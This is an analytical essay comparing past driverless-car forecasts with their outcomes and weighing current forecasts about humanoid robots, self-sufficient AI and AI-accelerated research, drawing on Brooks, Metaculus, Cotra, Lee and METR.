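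Binder argues that opposition can delay robots but hardly stop them, because if one state forbids them, investors will build next door and the first state will lose the income. This is convincing for factories, which can sell their products anywhere, but much less so for taxis, building sites, hotels and care homes. A passenger in Boston can't use a driverless taxi in Phoenix, so a city that forbids driverless taxis can keep its drivers' jobs, though passengers will pay more for rides. Much physical work has to be done where the customer is, and local opposition to using robots for it could last for years.

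## Forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

Many forecasts about driverless cars gave dates that have now passed, so they can be checked. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who doubts that robots can become dexterous without touch, keeps a list of 20 forecasts that senior executives had made by 2017. Their dates centred on 2020 (Brooks, *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*). Eighteen of the 20 were due by the end of 2025, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) found that none of them had come true, even late.

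These are some of the best-known promises from that period:

| Who | Year | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people using self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020 |
| Nissan | 2013 | Several self-driving models on sale by 2020 | None went on sale |
| Ford | 2016 | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford gave up on the project in 2022 |
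| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | A Tesla driving itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla didn't make the trip |
| General Motors | 2017 | Driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Cruise opened to the public in 2022 and stopped in 2023 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla first ran a few with no employee on board in January 2026 |

Some of these forecasts came true late, and others never came true. Brin allowed five years for something that took eight. Ford never produced the car, so a later date would not have made its forecast right.

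Musk has continued to set target dates. In October 2025 he said that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, and in November he cut the target to about 60, according to Brooks. He also wanted the service to reach six more areas by the end of the year, including Phoenix, Miami and Houston, but Tesla had no driverless service in any of them by then. It has since opened one in Houston, months late. The million robotaxis he forecast are already about six years overdue.

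### Pessimists who were wrong

In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. They thought nobody could write down all the rules a driver follows. Six years later, Google revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with people on board ready to take over.

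At a 2014 symposium on automated vehicles, the organisers asked experts when they would trust a fully robotic car to take their children to school. More than half said 2030 at the earliest, and about one in ten said never. By 2020, the public could ride in driverless taxis near Phoenix. The question was about trusting a car with a child, so the taxis don't prove the experts wrong. But many of them expected to wait far longer than carmakers were promising.

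Brooks's largest error was in the same direction. In January 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He admits in his scorecard that by the start of 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count the prediction as a full miss, because remote workers help the cars and the cars don't always stop where he asks. The objection about drop-offs is fair, but the one about remote help is weaker, at least on the question of who does the work, because Waymo has about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars.

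Brooks also wrote in 2018 that driverless cars wouldn't simply fit into existing roads, and that cities and people would need decades to adapt. Waymo has since opened in 14 cities without anyone rebuilding the streets, although it has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars. Brooks was closer to the truth about the timing, since Waymo still provides only about 1% of American taxi and ride-hailing trips.

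### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks reviews his 2018 predictions every January. In mid-2026 he published an extra review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in which he settled several of them early. The table draws on that review.

| Prediction | Dates he gave | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo would have to open in 36 more cities in 13 months |
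| A city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | Not before 2027, but by 2031 | He knows of no city with plans, except perhaps Singapore |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | He has seen no dependable demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot carries parcels from a van into a house | Not before 2028 | He has seen no plausible demonstration |
| An expensive home robot copes with the steps and clutter of almost any US home | Not before 2030 | Open |
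| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 | Open |

This record supports Brooks against people who expected robots within a few years, but it is much weaker evidence that he can tell when robots will arrive. A "not before" prediction fails only if something happens early, so it counts as correct even if the thing never happens. Someone who had written "not before 2100" for all four robot predictions in the table would also have a perfect score so far. Predictions that also give a latest date are easier to get wrong, and one of those now looks likely to fail because Brooks was too optimistic about cities. He thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall.

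His newest prediction about humanoids is harder to judge. He expects that their dexterity in real use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he says it may improve markedly in that time. A robot with far less dexterity than a person could still stock shelves well enough to replace a worker. Brooks also has a commercial interest in the question, because his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots.

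### How the choice of forecasts changes the score

Past forecasts have erred in both directions, so judging by only one group of them is misleading. The executives of 2017 expected robots too soon, while Levy, Murnane and the 2014 experts underestimated machines. Steven Shladover, who expected limited driverless services during the 2020s, was more accurate than either group, but few people collect forecasts like his because they are less striking.

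The executives' 18 missed dates are also weaker evidence than 18 independent misses would be. The executives had seen similar demonstrations and were competing for the same investors and engineers. One shared mistake about how quickly cars would become reliable could have made all their dates wrong.

A survey that asks the same people about many tasks is a fairer test of forecasting. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would match people at various tasks. They typically answered about 2022 for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, and 2026 for writing a good high-school essay. Chatbots could write such essays by 2023, but robots were still folding more slowly than people in 2026. The researchers had therefore underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in manual skill.

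### What forecasters expect now

In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee forecast when "self-sufficient AI" might arrive. Cotra defines this as AI systems with enough factories, mines, power stations and robots to keep growing in number without any human labour. Her forecast was "More likely than not within 10 years." Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he saw a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

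Self-sufficient AI is in one respect a much harder target than machines doing half of physical work, because even the last 1% of tasks can't depend on people. But it is also easier in that AI systems would need to automate only the work that keeps them running, which doesn't include jobs like hotel cleaning. Cotra also counts routes that don't need ordinary robots, such as tiny machines based on biology. Her forecast therefore can't be converted into a probability for the claim about 2031.

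Lee and Cotra are closer on easier milestones. Lee thinks AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces at least ten years before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He expects that a society run this way would still need tens of millions of workers, because the tasks left for people would be scattered among mines, forests and telephone poles. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough.

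Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has published a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI. Its other robotics questions include *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* and an older one on household robots (Metaculus, 2024). The table also includes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues and a Bank of America forecast that Fortune (2026) reported in March.

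| Forecast | Date or probability | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years | Ability and production |
| Lee: self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years | Ability and production |
| Metaculus: robots on sale can "build a personal computer on their own" | August 2030 (as of June 2026) | Ability |
| Metaculus: general-purpose robots can "build a small house on their own" | August 2032 (as of December 2026) | Ability |
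| Metaculus: a "reliable and general household robot" | August 2032 (as of October 2025) | Ability |
| AI researchers: a machine can wire a new house | About 2040 | Ability |
| Metaculus: a "$500 billion project aimed at scaling robot manufacturing" before 2031 | 80% (as of December 2026) | Production |
| Bank of America: 1.2 million humanoids shipped a year | 2030 | Production |

The Metaculus estimates are rough. Only 16 people had answered the question about the house and 19 the one about the computer, so a few new forecasters could move either date by years. Forecasts can also change quickly. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot "capable of learning new tasks via video" would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, they had raised it to 74%.

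None of the forecasts in the table is about displacement. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* comes closest, comparing future US employment in that work with 2025. But it would count jobs, not the hours of work that machines had taken over. In another survey, which Verdict describes, 65 experts in Britain and Japan expected robots to do 39% of home chores by 2033, but most of that work is unpaid and so falls outside the claim.

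### What robot makers predict

Companies that sell robots often give the earliest dates, and they gain customers and investors if people believe those dates. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expected robots in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, while manufacturers worldwide will probably ship around 54,000 humanoids in 2026.

Musk said in July 2024 that he hoped to be making humanoids in large numbers for other companies in 2026. He now expects the first deliveries around the end of 2027. Even forecasts for the current year can be far off. In March, Bank of America expected 90,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, about two-thirds more than the likely total. Firms count humanoids differently, but that probably can't explain the whole gap.

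Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. At the end of 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that several leaders of humanoid companies thought people were expecting too much of their robots. One of them, Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, said his company was still working out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work". The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, predicted that home humanoids in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product". His prediction was largely right. 1X has sold some home humanoids, but Figure's best results came from homes it had rented, and Tesla has kept most of its robots.

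### The case for early dates

All these dates could be too late if AI is speeding up its own development. The best evidence that it is comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, where Cotra works, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

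The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's main benchmark result at 1.9 times the old pace (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

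Faster AI progress will bring capable robots sooner only if better AI also leads to better robots. Cotra expects it to, because she thinks software holds robots back more than hardware does. If software were the only obstacle, ten years of progress at the old pace would take five years at twice that pace. It would take almost eight years at 1.3 times the old pace and just over three at three times, and METR said neither speed would surprise it.

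The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, goes much further. He guesses that the world could be making a billion humanoids a year about a year after superintelligence arrives, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. He assumes that this AI would oversee every stage of production and that governments would waive their usual rules. If each robot did the work of three people, a billion a year could replace 400 million workers in about seven weeks. Without superintelligence, he thinks a wartime effort might reach a billion a year in around five years, which would require production to grow about tenfold every year. He takes combat aircraft in the Second World War as his model, but by his own rough estimate their output grew about tenfold over the first year or two and then only about doubled each year.

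### Why robots may not keep pace

METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, mostly computer tasks with clear answers. A robot hand, by contrast, has to pick things up at ordinary speed, and its weak parts may not show until it has been used for months. Forethought's researchers take very rapid industrial growth seriously, but they expect it to start later and go more slowly than rapid progress in AI. Their reasons include the wide range of physical tasks and the cost of collecting data on them. Building factories and getting permits also takes time after the software is ready.

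Suppose robots would need ten years at the old pace to become ready for most physical jobs. AI can speed up the research that takes part of that time, but not the trials, repairs, construction and permits that take the rest.

| Share of the ten years that AI can't shorten | Total if the rest goes twice as fast | Total if the rest goes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 1 year |
| 25% | 6.3 years | 3.3 years |
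| 50% | 7.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 75% | 8.8 years | 7.8 years |

If the work would take ten years without AI, and AI can't shorten half of it, then even a tenfold speed-up in the other half would still leave a total of five and a half years. The ten years are only an assumption, but whatever the starting number, the total would fall by less than half.

Optimists can answer that the physical share isn't fixed. Ten thousand robots can get as much practice in a week as ten robots can in 19 years, and Tesla plans to have at least ten thousand practising. Better simulations could replace some trials, and AI could choose the remaining ones more carefully. Governments that badly wanted robots could issue permits quickly. The first robots could also be crude. A factory might accept one that had to stay plugged in and wore out after a year, if it was cheap enough.

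This answer is convincing for practice, because many robots can practise at once, but less so for durability. Engineers can age a gear faster by running it day and night, but they can't learn in a week how a robot hand will fail after two years of wet floors and dropped tools. The answer is also weak for work among the public. Waymo could update its whole fleet within days, but its cars entered closed freeway lanes again months after the first recall.

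Cotra and Lee also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the world's chip factories vanishes and only the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know the settings and quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on those jobs because it pays to automate them, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her first point is stronger for jobs with many workers or high profits than for thousands of small repair jobs that few companies would pay to record. For robots to take over those repairs, AI would also have to be able to learn by trial and error.

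### What old forecasts can teach

Executives who made forecasts about driverless cars in 2017 got their dates wrong even though the technology had changed. Neural networks had transformed image recognition a few years earlier, and cars could detect their surroundings much better than before. Optimists now say that the record of driverless cars no longer applies because the technology has changed since, but the executives could have made the same argument about older failures.

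In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks calls the belief that "this time is different" a mistake. He argues that research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, that even software usually needs 20 years or more to spread, and that reshaping an economy takes over 50 years. He thinks people go wrong when they see quick progress in a laboratory and expect the economy to change at the same speed.

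His examples support the distinction between these speeds better than they support the numbers. He chose them afterwards, and some technologies have spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within a few months of its release, and autonomous mining trucks spread quickly in China after a slow start elsewhere. Brooks was surprised by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total number of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for a complex technology. If humanoid shipments grew at that rate from 2026, they would reach only about 270,000 in 2031. Shipments more than tripled in 2026, although from a very low base.

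Past forecasts are most useful when we know why they failed, because some causes change with the technology and others don't. Levy and Murnane's reason for pessimism no longer applies, since a neural network can learn to drive without anyone writing down the rules. Large AI models have also reduced the problem of unfamiliar scenes, though it is hard to know by how much. But companies still gain from announcing early dates, machines still wear out, and the last few failures are still the hardest to remove. These causes apply to robot cleaners in 2026 as much as they did to driverless cars in 2017. They are good reasons to expect robots later than their manufacturers predict, but they aren't enough to estimate whether the delay will be closer to three years or thirty.

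### Disagreements about words

Some of the disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. When a Waymo car requests advice from a remote worker, Brooks will say that the car isn't truly driverless, and Waymo's supporters will disagree. They would do better to ask how many hours of human work each ride takes.

The wording of a question can also change the answer by decades. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked others the same question about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. Both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them.

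People also interpret "general" differently. Forecasters on Metaculus expected a general household robot in 2032, but a robot that can change a nappy only in 2041. Many parents would expect a general household robot to be able to change a nappy. Brooks expects companies to give their humanoids wheels, extra arms and simple grippers and still call them humanoids. If he is right, he and the manufacturers could disagree about whether humanoids succeeded, because he could say that the original idea failed.

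Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about evidence, and they named observations that would change their minds. Cotra would expect later dates if general-purpose robot software stopped improving. Lee would expect earlier ones if the number of humanoids rose very quickly, even if they weren't especially good. The growth in 2026 is slight evidence against his view, but few of the new humanoids do paid physical work, and he also wants to see them become cheap and easy to repair. Cotra would like someone to regularly count the people needed to keep today's AI systems running, from the mines to the chip factories. She guesses there are tens of millions.
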